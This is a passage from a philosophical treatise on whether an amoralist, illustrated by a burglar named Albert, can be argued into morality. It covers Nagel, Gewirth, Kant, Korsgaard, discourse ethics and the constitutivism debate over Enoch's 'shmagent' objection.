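He imagines an impersonal observer who knows every fact about every person, including what each person's experience is like. The observer knows that Albert feels like Albert and that Brenda feels like Brenda. According to Thomas, if the observer also controlled what everyone does, it would have no reason to make Albert promote his own interests over Brenda's, because her experiences are just as real. It would still have Albert feed himself and look after his health, but only because that is more efficient than having someone else do it.

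If the observer then jumps into Albert's mind, it seems to discover that it is Albert, and this seems to give it a reason to favour him. Thomas replies that the observer has discovered nothing, because it already knew that Albert has the experience of being Albert, and when Albert thinks "I am Albert" he only repeats this fact. Without a new fact, Thomas argues, there is no new reason, so Albert has no reason to put himself first either. He would have one if other people's experiences were less real than his own, so by claiming such a reason he implicitly treats them as less real.

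This argument avoids Sturgeon's main objection. The baseball player does not have to forget that he is the runner on first base, because Thomas thinks that knowing this could never give him a reason to favour himself. Once the player has taken all the facts into account, he has no more reason to promote his own success than any other player's.

The claim that "I am Albert" adds no information is doubtful. Suppose a woman in a supermarket hears that the owner of a grey van has left its lights on. She feels sorry for the owner and carries on shopping until she remembers that she came in the grey van today. She then has a reason to go back to the car park. She seems to have learned something, even though the announcement had already told her whose lights were on. Thomas can explain part of this. He says knowing who we are tells us which body we control, and so which actions are open to us. He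 denies only that it makes our own interests more worth promoting.

His inference from the observer to Albert is harder to defend. The observer has no needs or relationships of its own, so its having no reason to favour Albert does not show that Albert has no reason to favour himself. A referee has no reason to want either team to win, but the players do. An egoist thinks Albert has a special reason to relieve his pain because it is *his*, and the observer has no pain of its own.

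The egoist also doesn't need to say that Albert learns something new. If each person has a special reason to relieve his or her own pain, an omniscient observer would have known this, and known that it applied to Albert, before jumping into Albert's mind. Thomas assumes that there are no such truths for the observer to know, but that is what he and the egoist disagree about.

Even if these objections failed, Thomas's conclusion would not establish altruism. He says that the observer treats everyone's interests equally because it has no reason to do otherwise. That does not give it a reason to promote anyone's interests, and without one it could just as well do nothing. Similarly, Albert could accept that he has no reason to care more about his own headache than about Brenda's, and conclude that neither headache gives him a reason to fetch the aspirin. To reach altruism, he must also accept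 that his own pain gives him a reason to relieve it. Most people accept this, but it is a further premise.

Gewirth begins with what an agent needs in order to act, while Nagel begins with a person's conception of herself as one among others. Whether Nagel's starting point avoids presupposing a vulnerable agent is a separate question. Gewirth concludes that Brenda has rights, which Albert violates if he steals her silver. Nagel concludes that her interests give Albert reasons to leave the silver alone and to bring her an aspirin, but Albert must weigh these reasons against others, and they do not by themselves give her a claim on him. Both arguments face the same difficulty. A critic of stage III of Gewirth's argument can say that Albert ought to look after himself and Brenda ought to look after herself, which in Nagel's terms means that their reasons are subjective. If Nagel had proved that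 all reasons are objective, he would have shown that Brenda's needs give Albert reasons too, which would have closed much of the gap in stage III.

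## Kant and Korsgaard: from valuing one's own ends to valuing every person

Gewirth and Nagel both have difficulty getting from Albert's reasons to Brenda's. Kant starts from something more basic, the freedom that Albert must attribute to himself whenever he decides what to do. Korsgaard builds on Kant, but she agrees with the critics that consistency alone cannot turn Brenda's reasons into reasons for Albert. She argues instead that reasons are public from the start.

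### Kant's argument from freedom

Kant gave his argument in the third section of the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), usually called *Groundwork* III. He had already worked out that the moral law would have to be a categorical imperative, a command that holds for every rational being whatever it happens to want. Its first formula is to act only on a maxim that we could at the same time will as a universal law. A maxim is the principle behind an action, such as "I will rob a house when I am short of money". Kant still had to show that the categorical imperative binds anyone.

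Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, sets out the opening argument in five steps. Applied to Albert, they are roughly these:

1. When Albert decides what to do, he cannot regard anything outside his will as settling the matter. He must act under the idea of freedom.
2. The will is a kind of cause, and causes operate according to laws. So Albert's will must have a law or principle.
3. If something outside his will imposed that law, his will would not be free. So the law must be its own.
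4. A will that has no other law to follow is bound only by principles that are laws because of their form, and for Kant this means their universality.
5. The categorical imperative tells Albert to follow just such principles. So it is the law of a free will.

The first step concerns how Albert must make decisions, not whether he *is* free. In the *Groundwork*, Kant first defines freedom only negatively, as the will's ability to be effective without alien causes determining it. Alien causes include Albert's own desires. He may doubt that anyone has this ability, but he cannot decide whether to go upstairs by waiting to see which desire moves him.

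The second step is less secure, because it moves from laws that describe how causes work to a law about what Albert ought to do. Korsgaard defends it by pointing out that a will always chooses for a reason, and that reasons come from principles. Albert therefore has some principle, but it need not be a moral one.

Korsgaard makes this point herself in her 1992 lectures, published in *The Tanner Lectures on Human Values* (2024) and revised as *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She uses "categorical imperative" only for the bare requirement to act on maxims one can will as laws. The "moral law" also requires that all rational beings could agree to act on those maxims together in a workable system of cooperation. *Groundwork* III establishes only the bare requirement, because it does not settle what the law must cover. If Albert's law covers only the desire of the moment, he will behave like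 what Harry Frankfurt calls a wanton. If it covers the interests of his whole life, he will be an egoist. It becomes the moral law only if it covers every rational being, and Albert can be free without accepting a law that broad.

### The circle and the "fact of reason"

Kant raised a different worry, that he might have assumed freedom only for the sake of the moral law and then inferred the moral law from freedom. If our only reason to think Albert is free is that he has moral obligations, we cannot use his freedom to prove that he has them.

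Kant's solution was to distinguish two standpoints. Albert is part of the natural world, where his appetites have causes like everything else. But he also finds in himself a capacity to reason that does more than register what his senses supply, so he must think of himself as belonging to a "world of understanding" as well. This gives him a reason to think himself free that does not come from morality. But it supports freedom of thought better than freedom of action, because Albert might be able to judge impartially whether the house is empty and still be unable to want anything except the silver.

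Korsgaard asks why Kant thought he needed anything beyond the five steps, since whatever reason requires, it presumably requires of us in so far as we are rational. Kant thought the instrumental principle was analytic, or true by virtue of the concepts involved: a rational person who wills an end also wills the necessary means. But in *Groundwork* he says that analysing the concept of an absolutely good will does not reveal that its maxim can be a universal law. He thought a third concept had to connect the two, the positive concept of freedom, which is the idea of a will that is its own law. Korsgaard thinks Kant was wrong to treat the instrumental and categorical imperatives so differently. In her view, both arise from what it is to bring things about by reasoning, and anyone who acts is subject to both.

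In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant wrote that the moral law neither needs nor can have a deduction, by which he meant a justification of a principle's authority. He called our awareness of the law a "fact of reason" and held that we learn from it that we are free. In his example, a prince threatens to hang a man unless the man gives false evidence against an honest person. The man may not be sure that he would refuse, but he must admit that he could, because he knows that he ought to.

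Many commentators, following Dieter Henrich's work of 1960, believe that by the second *Critique* Kant had given up on the argument of *Groundwork* III and was simply asserting what he had failed to prove. Korsgaard mentions Karl Ameriks's report that Kant, at the very end of his career, called his practical philosophy "dogmatic". She agrees that Kant had yet to explain why the moral law binds us, but thinks he still had an argument for what the law says and so did not rely on intuition for its content. She thinks that the second *Critique* comes closer to the truth and that a good argument would combine elements of both books.

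Onora O'Neill, Pauline Kleingeld and Beyleveld deny that Kant retreated. In *Transcendental Arguments for a Categorical Imperative as Arguments from Agential Self-Understanding*, Beyleveld points out that Kant says the second *Critique* presupposes the *Groundwork*'s justification of the moral law's formula, and that Kant rules out only a deduction by theoretical reason. Kant also denied that the fact of reason was an empirical fact, so he cannot have meant merely that most people believe in morality. Beyleveld takes him to mean that the law is dialectically necessary, in Gewirth's sense.

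If Kant did retreat, he no longer had an argument to offer the amoralist. The man threatened with hanging already believes that he ought to tell the truth, but the amoralist does not believe she has any such obligation. On Beyleveld's reading, Kant does have an argument for her, but he would then have to show, as Gewirth does, that she misunderstands what it is to be an agent.

### Korsgaard's argument from practical identity

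Korsgaard starts with a lawyer whose rich client has died and left his money to medical research. Among his papers, the lawyer finds a later will that leaves everything to a nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. She could suppress this will without anyone finding out. She disapproves of the idea, but she has read Hume and thinks her disapproval merely reflects the harm that injustice usually does. This injustice would do only good, so she decides to be guided by usefulness instead. Korsgaard argues that the inclination to do what is useful is one more inclination, and the lawyer can ask whether it, too, is really a reason.

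The argument then goes as follows:

1. A reflective being can step back from any desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. As long as she is reflecting, she needs an answer before she can go ahead.
2. She answers by asking whether she could make it her law to act on the desire. Her law expresses her practical identity, which is a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living.
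3. Her particular identities, such as being a lawyer or somebody's friend, give her particular reasons and obligations. She could lose or give up any of them.
4. She could not do without all of them, because she would then have no reasons. She needs some practical identity because she is human, which for Korsgaard means being an animal that reflects on what to do.
5. So her particular identities can give her reasons only if she also treats being human as an identity that matters.
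6. So she must value her own humanity if she is to act for reasons at all.

Korsgaard illustrates the second premise with three maxims adapted from Plato. I may keep my weapon because I want it, and I may refuse to return yours because you have gone mad and might hurt someone. But I may not refuse to return yours because I want it for myself. This third maxim has the same purpose as the first and the same action as the second. Korsgaard concludes that a maxim is good when its action and purpose are related in a way that makes it fit to be a law. The example is persuasive, but it assumes that the law has to be acceptable to the weapon's owner. An egoist whose law covers only his own life could will the third maxim.

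To support the fifth premise, Korsgaard considers communitarians, who hold that people need ties to particular communities and traditions. Someone who argues that life is meaningless without such ties is making a plea on behalf of human beings in general, not only speaking as a member of his own community, and he assumes that it matters whether human beings get what they need. This is a fair point about people who make that argument, but it doesn't apply to a villager who loves her village and has no theory about what human beings need.

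The sixth step is harder to accept. Kant thought that things are important because they are important to us, and inferred that we must take ourselves to be important. But a glass of water may be valuable to a man because he is thirsty, and he does not have to value his thirst. Korsgaard could reply that thirst only prompts him to drink, whereas his humanity allows him to treat the prompting as a reason. She still needs the premise that whatever gives things their value must itself be valuable. She says that the alternative is to admit that there are no reasons at all. That would contradict Albert's belief that he has a reason to steal the silver, but it does not show that the premise is true.

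### The Mafioso

If obligations come from identities, people with appalling identities would seem to have appalling obligations. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen raised this objection in his comments on Korsgaard's lectures, and her book includes those comments. He imagined an idealised Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and sees no point in relieving suffering or keeping promises for their own sake. When the code requires something hideous and he is tempted to run away, he makes himself do it, because otherwise he could no longer think of himself as the man he is. Everything Korsgaard says about identity and obligation appears to be true of him.

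Korsgaard accepted much of this. She replied that the Mafioso's obligation is real in a sense, because he has endorsed the code and endorsement creates obligations, but that he has a deeper obligation to give up being a Mafioso. Reflection has its own rule, which is to continue until no further question remains. If he asked why being strong and honourable matters, he would find that it matters only because his humanity does. If her other arguments are sound, he would then have to value humanity in everyone, including his victims.

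So practical identity lets Korsgaard explain why obligations bind people, but it does not by itself establish morality. Her answer to Cohen relies entirely on the sixth step and on a further step from the Mafioso's humanity to everyone else's. It also leaves unclear what he should do when the code tells him to kill someone. Korsgaard denies that moral obligations always override others, but she also says that people must give up whatever is fundamentally inconsistent with the value of humanity. Beyleveld objects that this is incoherent, because all of a person's other commitments must be consistent with a categorical imperative. Beyleveld seems right, at least in the Mafioso's case. Telling the man that he has a real obligation to kill and a deeper one not to may describe his state of mind well, but it guides him only if the deeper obligation overrides the other.

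### Does understanding a reason mean having it?

Suppose that Albert does value his own humanity. Like Williams, Korsgaard denies that consistency then requires him to value Brenda's, and she thinks this objection applies to Nagel as well as to Gewirth. She adds that even if their arguments worked, they would show only that Albert has a duty to himself to treat Brenda well, whereas she wants to show that he owes it to Brenda.

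She therefore turns to Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument against the possibility of a private language. Such a language would have words for things that only one person could ever know about. Suppose I have a sensation that I can describe in no other way than by calling it "S", and I say "That was S" whenever it comes back. Korsgaard's version of the argument, and her extension of it to reasons, goes roughly like this:

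1. To say that a word means something is to say that one *ought* to use or understand it in a certain way.
2. An "ought" takes two, a legislator who lays down the rule and a citizen who follows it and could get it wrong. With "S", nothing would count as getting it wrong.
3. So meanings cannot be essentially private.
4. To say that something is a reason is also to say that one ought to do something because of it.
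5. So reasons cannot be essentially private either, and other people can share them.

Korsgaard thinks that we share reasons as readily as we share meanings. If Brenda calls Albert's name on the stairs, he cannot hear it as mere noise. She has given him a reason to stop, and if he carries on he is ignoring her. Korsgaard takes up Nagel's example of the man who torments a stranger, but she stresses that the victim is speaking to him. The victim makes him hear her as *someone*, just as he is someone, and so makes him see that her objection obliges him.

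The argument about language shows at most that people must be *able* to share reasons, not that they already do. An interpreter at a peace conference may understand each side's reasons and explain them perfectly without having a reason to want either side to get its way. Similarly, the amoralist can understand why Brenda has a reason to want the burglary to stop, explain that reason clearly, and still deny that it is a reason for her too.

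The second step causes another difficulty when Korsgaard applies it to reasons. On her own account, the legislator and the citizen can be two aspects of one person, the self that reflects and the self that acts. Albert makes it his principle to look after himself, and he can fail to do so by drinking too much before a burglary. He can get this principle wrong and others can understand it, so it passes Wittgenstein's test without giving Brenda any say.

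Korsgaard is more persuasive when she describes what it is like to be spoken to. Most people who hear a cry of pain take it as a reason to stop what they are doing, and they need an excuse to ignore it. This counts against the view that egoism is everyone's natural starting point. But it is evidence about how most people respond, and the amoralist is by definition an exception.

### Whether Gewirth needs public reasons

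Beyleveld denies that Gewirth's argument starts from private reasons. If reasons were essentially private, nobody could intelligibly act for the sake of another person's interests, and it would be absurd for Gewirth to argue that everyone must. Gewirth also does not need Korsgaard's stronger claim that reasons are public by nature, since he tries to prove only that the reasons an agent must accept as an agent are public.

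Beyleveld also thinks that Korsgaard brings in Wittgenstein at the wrong place. He divides her example of the tormentor into five steps, addressed to the tormentor:

1. You think that other people have an obligation not to torment you.
2. You think that they have it simply because you are human.
3. So you must accept the same obligation towards them if they are human.
4. If you hear my call to stop as an objection, you must recognise that I am human.
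5. So you must accept that you have an obligation to stop.

According to Beyleveld, Wittgenstein is relevant only to the fourth step, which concerns how to apply a moral principle to a particular person. Gewirthians use the precautionary argument for this. The first three steps are supposed to establish the principle, and they have the same form as the move from "I have the generic rights because I am an agent" to "so do you".

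This is a good diagnosis of Korsgaard's argument, but it does little to help Gewirth. The first step assumes what stage II of his argument was meant to prove. Korsgaard can also restate her objection so that it no longer depends on reasons being *essentially* private. Albert and Brenda may be able to share their reasons without having to, which is the gap between distributive and collective universalisation.

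Beyleveld has a better answer to Korsgaard's complaint that Gewirth's argument would produce only duties about Brenda, not duties owed to her. Any duty Albert has to respect Brenda's freedom and well-being holds only as long as she wants him to respect them. She can release him from it but he cannot release himself, which is a good sign that he owes it to her.

### Rights that can be waived and duties to oneself

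Gewirth and Kant differ most clearly in practice over a person's power to release others from their duties to her. In addition to the formula about universal laws, Kant stated the categorical imperative as the Formula of Humanity, which requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves as well as in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. Suppose Brenda wants to sell a healthy kidney to pay for her college course. On Gewirth's view, she may waive her right to an undamaged body, so a surgeon who operates with her consent does not violate it. Kant held that nobody may maim, damage or kill herself for the sake of ends she happens to have, except in special cases such as saving a life. On his view, Brenda would wrong herself by selling the kidney, so her consent would not make the operation permissible.

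In *Gewirth versus Kant on Kant's Maxim of Reason*, Beyleveld traces the difference to the instrumental principle. Gewirth's agent must defend what she needs for action *because* she needs it for her purposes, so she is exempt if she is willing to accept the damage. The argument extends this requirement to everyone, along with its exception, which gives each agent authority over what others may do to her. The exception lapses only when an agent's willingness to be harmed would do disproportionate damage to other agents against their will.

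For Kant, a rational being necessarily regards her own existence as an end in itself. Beyleveld replies that this could mean two things. If a person's humanity is her power to choose, she cannot treat it merely as a means when she voluntarily sells a kidney, because she is exercising that power in doing so. If her humanity is her continued existence as an agent, the argument from choice does not show that she must preserve it. Choosing a purpose makes it hers, and the purpose she chooses might be to end her life. Korsgaard partly agrees, since she thinks there can be good reasons for suicide, such as preserving the identity and values by which one has lived.

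Beyleveld also argues for a stronger conclusion, that consistent Kantians ought to accept the PGC. Kantians accept that the instrumental principle binds every agent unconditionally, and Kant held that there is only one categorical imperative, so Beyleveld infers that the instrumental principle must help determine that imperative's content. But the instrumental principle requires Brenda to take the means to her ends *or give them up*. If Kant is right that she may not sell her kidney, she can obey both that prohibition and the instrumental principle by finding the money elsewhere or giving up the course. The instrumental principle therefore neither supports nor rules out a duty to herself. Beyleveld's earlier point about choice, rather than this argument, casts doubt on the duty Kant claims she has.

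### Beyleveld's proof from the possibility of self-contradiction

Beyleveld returned to Kant in a 2026 chapter, in the same collection as Bambauer's defence of Gewirth. He separates two claims. The first is that every human agent must accept the PGC in order to understand that she can act, and the second is that this makes the PGC binding on what she does. The possibility of self-contradiction, which his title presents as proof of a categorical imperative, matters mainly to the second claim.

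In 1979, Millard Shumaker objected that an agent might contradict herself by rejecting the PGC and not care. Beyleveld answers that the PGC can be an imperative only if she is able to do this, since a rule she could not break would describe her behaviour rather than prescribe it. Her possible indifference to the contradiction therefore does not show that the PGC fails to bind her.

A Humean will reply that a requirement of pure reason cannot move anyone without a desire, and that a requirement binds an agent only if it can move her. Beyleveld holds that Humeans cannot prove that pure reason is unable to move people, and that they assume what is in dispute when they say that all imperatives depend on desires. He does not try to prove that pure reason can move people.

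Beyleveld also admits that his defence is circular, as he thinks Kant's was. The ancient sceptics pointed out that a dispute about the standard of truth can be settled only by using some standard, which is then also in dispute. Beyleveld replies that some circles are unavoidable. Anyone who raises the sceptics' problem, or asks what she ought to do, is already using the powers by which she understands herself as a thinker and an agent. She cannot coherently use those powers to deny the authority of what they require.

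This answers Shumaker, because being indifferent to a requirement does not cancel it. It is less effective against the Humean. If neither side can prove its view about reason and motivation, the categorical imperative remains possible, but the Humean may fairly ask for more than possibility. Beyleveld thinks the requirements of self-understanding provide what is missing, so the second claim depends on what those requirements are.

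For the first claim, Beyleveld again relies mainly on the sufficiency of agency, but he adds an argument that recalls Korsgaard's legislator and citizen. Critics say that an agent who reasons only from her own point of view can never reach a principle that binds people mutually. Beyleveld replies that her point of view already contains a kind of dialogue. To ask what she ought to do, she must be able to imagine holding different views while remaining herself. So she must think of herself both as this particular person and as a human agent, a description that could also apply to someone else. Kant had made thinking from the position of everyone else a maxim of ordinary human understanding.

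Albert can do all of this. He can imagine having different views, and he can imagine how the burglary looks to Brenda in her bed, as a skilled burglar probably has to. He might conclude that he would want the intruder to leave if he were Brenda, and still carry on with the burglary.

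## Whether anyone can opt out of agency or of argument

So far, Albert has escaped each argument by rejecting one of its steps. Gewirth, Nagel, Kant and Korsgaard all derive norms from something he already does, and they assume that he can't stop doing it and so can't escape its norms. More radically, he might reject that assumption. Most activities can be given up. A chess player ought not to move her knight along a diagonal, but she can escape that "ought" by quitting the game. If Albert could quit being an agent in the same way, it would hardly matter whether the steps of the arguments were valid.

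Philosophers now use "constitutivism" for the view that the norms binding an agent follow from what it is to act or to be an agent. In *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, Ferrero (2009) says a constitutivist has to show both that the norms of rationality and morality follow from the features that make something an agent and that agency is not optional. A philosopher could show that agency is not optional without showing that it commits agents to morality.

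### Starting from argument

The discourse ethics of Apel and Habermas starts from arguing instead of acting. In a 1973 essay on the foundations of ethics, Apel held that a person who argues about anything, even physics, puts her claims to people who might object and owes them an answer if they do. An amoralist who demands a proof that she should be moral has therefore already accepted some norms for dealing with others. Apel thought that these norms have as firm a foundation as anything could have, because nobody can dispute them without contradicting herself or prove them without already relying on them.

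He had in mind a performative contradiction, which a speaker commits when what she states conflicts with something she must take for granted in order to state it. Habermas gave roughly this example in his essay "Discourse Ethics" (1983). A residents' committee announces, "We kept the tenants out of the meeting, and so we satisfied ourselves that the new rule is fair to everyone."

1. The committee presents the fairness of the rule as something it has found out, not merely decided.
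2. In doing so, it implies that the claim would survive the objections of anybody with something relevant to say.
3. The tenants are the people most likely to have such objections.
4. The committee admits that it reached its conclusion by making sure not to hear them.

What the members state conflicts with what they are doing when they state it. The sentence itself is not contradictory in the way that "this square is round" is, since a journalist could report the same facts about the committee without contradiction. The conflict also depends on the members' claim that the rule is fair, so a franker committee could announce "We kept the tenants out and got our way" without contradicting itself.

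Habermas took his list of the presuppositions of argument from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. In short, they are these:

- Anyone who can speak and act may take part.
- Everyone may question any claim, introduce any claim, and express attitudes, wishes and needs.
- Nobody may use coercion to stop others from exercising these rights.

Real discussions fall short of this, but Habermas thought that people who argue seriously have to suppose that theirs comes close enough. He argued that anyone who accepts these presuppositions, and who knows what it means to justify a norm, must also accept a principle he called U. According to U, a norm is valid only if everyone affected could freely accept the consequences that general observance of it would have for each person's interests. The argument relies heavily on the condition about knowing what it means to justify a norm, because someone who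 thought that a ruler could justify a norm by citing scripture might let everybody speak and still reject U.

### The sceptic who says nothing

The most obvious way to opt out of argument is to stay silent. Aristotle remarked that a person who denies the law of non-contradiction but will not say anything is no better than a plant, and Apel held a similar view. Staying silent does not amount to taking a position, and a sceptic who does so because she has worked out where arguing would lead has already argued the matter through with herself. Apel regarded solitary thinking as an inner dialogue governed by the same rules as public dialogue.

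Habermas did not think this was enough, and he also rejected Apel's claim to have found an ultimate foundation. He said instead that nobody has found an alternative to these presuppositions, and that any list of them might contain mistakes. He answered the silent sceptic by appealing to everyday life. She grew up among people who ask each other for explanations and hold each other to what they say, and he thought she could not withdraw from all of this for long except through suicide or serious mental illness.

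Habermas is probably right that hardly anybody can live without talking to other people. But Albert doesn't have to withdraw from all conversation. He can be honest with the friend who sells the silver for him and refuse to discuss burglary with Brenda. Habermas also replied to this, arguing that lying and manipulation depend on sincere speech because a lie works only if the hearer takes it for the truth. That shows that not everyone could lie all the time. It gives Albert a reason to hope that other people are sincere, but he can hope for that and still lie to Brenda.

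Talking to her might not commit him to much either. Suppose Brenda comes downstairs and they discuss whether the silver is Georgian. Albert hears her out, answers her objections and admits that her argument is better. Then he puts the silver in his bag and leaves. He has kept every rule on Habermas's list. Habermas himself pointed out that rules people cannot avoid inside a discussion may not hold for what they do outside it, and he criticised attempts to derive moral duties directly from the rules of argument. He therefore claimed to derive only U, a principle for testing norms, and left people to find out through actual discussion which norms pass.

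If Albert argued that he *may* take the silver, he would struggle to satisfy U, because Brenda is unlikely to be able to freely accept a rule permitting burglary. But he has this problem only if he claims to be in the right. Like the franker committee, he can say that he is taking the silver without saying that it is fair. Albrecht Wellmer, another philosopher in the same tradition, made a related criticism in 1986. He observed that the obligations of rational discussion concern arguments, whoever makes them, whereas moral obligations concern people, even those who argue badly.

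Gewirth's starting point is better in this respect, because Albert is certainly acting when he takes the silver, even if he is not arguing with anyone. If the norms of action forbid burglary, they therefore apply to him while he is committing it.

### Enoch's shmagent

Acting also looks much harder to give up than arguing, but Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, argued that this does not help. His targets were Korsgaard, who had come to hold that to act is to constitute oneself as a unified agent, and David Velleman, who holds that action aims at making sense to oneself. Enoch allowed that action might have such an aim, and even that all of morality might follow from it. A sceptic could still ask, "Why should I be an agent?", and might be happy to be a "shmagent", a being very similar to an agent but without the aim that makes something an agent, and to perform "shmactions" instead of actions.

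The comparison with chess explains why Enoch thought this question needed an answer. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, imagines a game in a building that is about to collapse. Advancing the rook may be the correct move, because it is most likely to lead to checkmate, but the player should get out. The rules and aim of chess determine which moves are good, but they don't give anyone a reason to play. If agency is like chess, the constitutivist can establish only that if you have a reason to be an agent, you have a reason to do what the norms of agency require. The reason to be an agent must then come from something other than agency, so agency is not the source of all our reasons.

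Albert could put the same question to Gewirth. He might grant that an agent who robs Brenda contradicts himself, but say that he will settle for being something other than an agent, which steals her silver without claiming any rights.

### Is there anywhere else to stand?

Ferrero argues that agency differs from chess in two respects. It has the largest jurisdiction of any activity, since playing chess, leaving a game and joining another are all things that agents do. It is also closed under reflection. A chess player can step outside the game to ask whether she should be playing, but someone who asks whether to be an agent is still weighing reasons, which is what agents do. A person can leave agency by killing herself, but she exercises agency in judging whether she has a good enough reason and in choosing means that will work. There may also be beings that are truly indifferent to reasons,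 and one of them might happen to make the sounds "Why should I be an agent?", but Ferrero compares it to a parrot that has learned to recite the objection.

Enoch had anticipated this kind of reply. He suggested that the sceptic might be stuck in the game of agency but play it half-heartedly and under protest, without accepting its aims as his own. Similarly, a woman forced at gunpoint to play chess could make only legal moves while caring only about staying alive. Ferrero answers that she is only pretending to play chess, and that because pretending is something people do on purpose, anyone who pretended to be an agent would be one.

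Velleman replied in *How We Get Along* (2009) by considering who might raise the question. An agent choosing between agency and shmagency is already subject to the norms of agency. A shmagent makes what Velleman calls a "shmoice" rather than a choice, and because it is not engaged in practical reasoning, it is in no position to demand reasons for acting.

Silverstein thinks that Ferrero and Velleman are on the right track but should stop talking about inescapability. Agency is easy to escape, since people do it whenever they fall asleep. Escaping it deliberately requires an action, but leaving an office also requires doing something in the office, and that doesn't make the office inescapable. Silverstein thinks agency is distinctive because questions about reasons make sense only when they are about agents. He imagines two different beings asking the question.

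An agent can ask whether to remain one, as she does when she wonders whether to take a nap or to jump on a grenade to save her comrades. Sometimes she should stop being an agent, but this doesn't undermine the norms of agency, because those norms make that the right answer. A shmagent can't ask the question, because it never acts for reasons. It is always in the position of a sleeper, who can't wake up for a reason because she can't yet do anything for a reason. Calling its behaviour "shmaction" doesn't show that it has reasons. Silverstein says that he could equally well announce that rocks perform "ractions", but that this would not reveal any reasons for rocks to do one thing rather than another.

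Silverstein's argument depends on the view that something can have reasons only if it can act on them. Many people would accept this about rocks, but it is less obvious for a patient under anaesthetic, who seems to have a reason to wake up before the hospital catches fire. A defender of Silverstein could say that the reason belongs to the doctors.

### Enoch's second paper and what followed

*Shmagency Revisited* (Enoch 2011), a reply to Velleman and Ferrero, made two points that later writers have had to deal with. Enoch objected that inferring "you should do this" from "you inescapably do this" is no better than inferring it from "you actually do this". A woman falling from a great height cannot help falling, and it would be odd to conclude that she ought to fall. He also complained that his critics had treated the sceptic as a real person and tried to catch him in a contradiction. For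 Enoch, the sceptic stands for a problem that arises from our own commitments. If a sceptic contradicts himself by asking a question, he may be a hypocrite, but the rest of us still face the question.

The point about inescapability is correct, and it counts against anyone who thinks that agency has authority because nobody can avoid it. Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, reports that Ferrero has since denied relying on that inference. Ferrero uses inescapability only to show that nobody can challenge agency from outside, and a constitutivist must explain separately where its norms get their force. He admits that his argument disarms the sceptic without refuting him, and he compares it with the modest transcendental arguments that survive Stroud's criticism. This doesn't trouble him, because showing that nobody can consistently reason their way to a particular doubt seems to him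 quite a strong result for a modest argument.

Constitutivists can also let the shmagent ask his question and deny that much depends on the answer. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent in the first place. In a roughly similar way, a woman born in France is subject to French law even if she never had a reason to be French. Silverstein agrees that the authority of agency's norms depends on a person's already being an agent, and he notes that Enoch leaves room for such a view. If being a reason simply consists in being suitably related to the aim of action, there is no further question about why an agent should care.

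This makes Enoch's objection less general than it first appeared. It defeats the idea that a norm has authority merely because nobody can escape it, but it does not show that reasons can apply to agents only if some other norm allows it. Constitutivists still need to explain what a reason is, and their explanation must be one that Albert has to accept.

Hanson (2025), in *How to Be an Epistemic Constitutivist (Without Being a Moral Constitutivist)*, argues that much of this debate has confused two ways of getting out of a norm. Some norms have no force of their own. A man who wears flip-flops to a formal dinner breaks a rule of etiquette, but he can reasonably ask why that matters. Other norms have a limited jurisdiction. If a chess player ought to move her queen but leaves for good to take a phone call, she breaks no rule of chess, because the rules don't determine whether she should keep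 playing. Hanson thinks norms that belong to an activity typically allow this second kind of exit. This model suits norms of belief, since nobody does anything wrong by failing to form beliefs about matters that don't interest her. Hanson finds it an awkward model for morality, and she thinks the distinction removes much of the force of Enoch's objection in the moral case.

Discourse ethics clearly faces this difficulty, because Albert breaks no rule of discussion by refusing to have one. Agency is more complicated. Suppose Brenda is lying injured at the foot of the cellar steps, and Albert takes a sleeping pill so that he won't be an agent for the next eight hours. Taking the pill is an action, so it is subject to the norms of agency, whereas the chess player broke no rule of chess by leaving the room. Given Ferrero's point about jurisdiction, if those norms require Albert to help Brenda,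 he violates them by taking the pill and can't escape his duty by deliberately ceasing to be an agent.

### Thin agency and rich agency

Ferrero expressly leaves aside whether they do. His defence relies on a very general notion of an agent as someone who can respond to reasons, ask for them and give them. Silverstein likewise distinguishes Enoch's objection from the complaint, pressed by Kieran Setiya, that agency is too thin to yield real guidance. In 2012 Evan Tiffany combined the two objections. He accepted that nobody can question agency from outside, but argued that this holds only for a minimal kind of agency, such as the ability to act for reasons. In his view, constitutivists switch to a more demanding kind when they derive substantial norms, and people can do without that kind.

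Leffler thinks that Tiffany moved too fast. Korsgaard does not add the categorical imperative to a minimal notion of agency that she has already defended. She claims that there is no acting without it, and it begs the question to assume that a lesser kind of agency exists. But Leffler then describes some beings that make the same difficulty hard to avoid. His Martians behave as Humeans think people do, on combinations of belief and desire. They never act on maxims that they could will as universal laws, so they are not agents in Korsgaard's sense. Yet they are intelligent and well informed. They consider facts for and against a course of action, give them different weights, and do what seems best on the whole. (His Saturnians do all this with "besires", single states of mind that both represent the world and move them to act.)

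These beings seem to have reasons, and they could ask each other whether to become agents of Korsgaard's kind. If the question makes sense when they ask it, there is a standpoint outside her kind of agency. Silverstein could insist that they have no reasons, but it is hard to believe this of a Martian who can explain why she took an umbrella. Leffler concludes that constitutivists can explain at most some of the reasons there are. (Whether a machine that wants only to make paperclips would be a Martian of this sort is a question for later.)

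A constitutivist therefore has to decide whether the Martians are agents. If they are, acting does not require a commitment to universal laws, and she needs another way to derive morality. If they are not, she may derive morality easily, but anyone who reasons as a Martian does can ignore her argument. The same choice arises for the other starting points.

| What the argument starts from | Who could do without it | What follows for those who have it |
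|---|---|---|
| Pursuing purposes and asking what to do | Sleepers and the dead, but nobody who is asking | Taking the necessary means or giving up the end |
| Trying to make sense to oneself (Velleman) | Someone who doesn't mind being a puzzle to herself | Pressure towards a coherent life, which may be a burglar's |
| Acting on laws one could will for everyone (Korsgaard) | Leffler's Martians, and perhaps Albert | Something close to morality, if the law covers every rational being |
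| Arguing under Habermas's rules | Anyone who bargains, threatens or keeps quiet | A fair hearing for everyone, and U if his derivation works |

Velleman limits his claim to what his starting point can justify. Phil Clark describes him as explaining first how practical reason can be objective and then how it supports morality, which is weaker than saying that it entails morality. The weaker claim allows for someone like Albert, who has thought of himself as a burglar for years and to whom going home empty-handed might make less sense than taking the silver.

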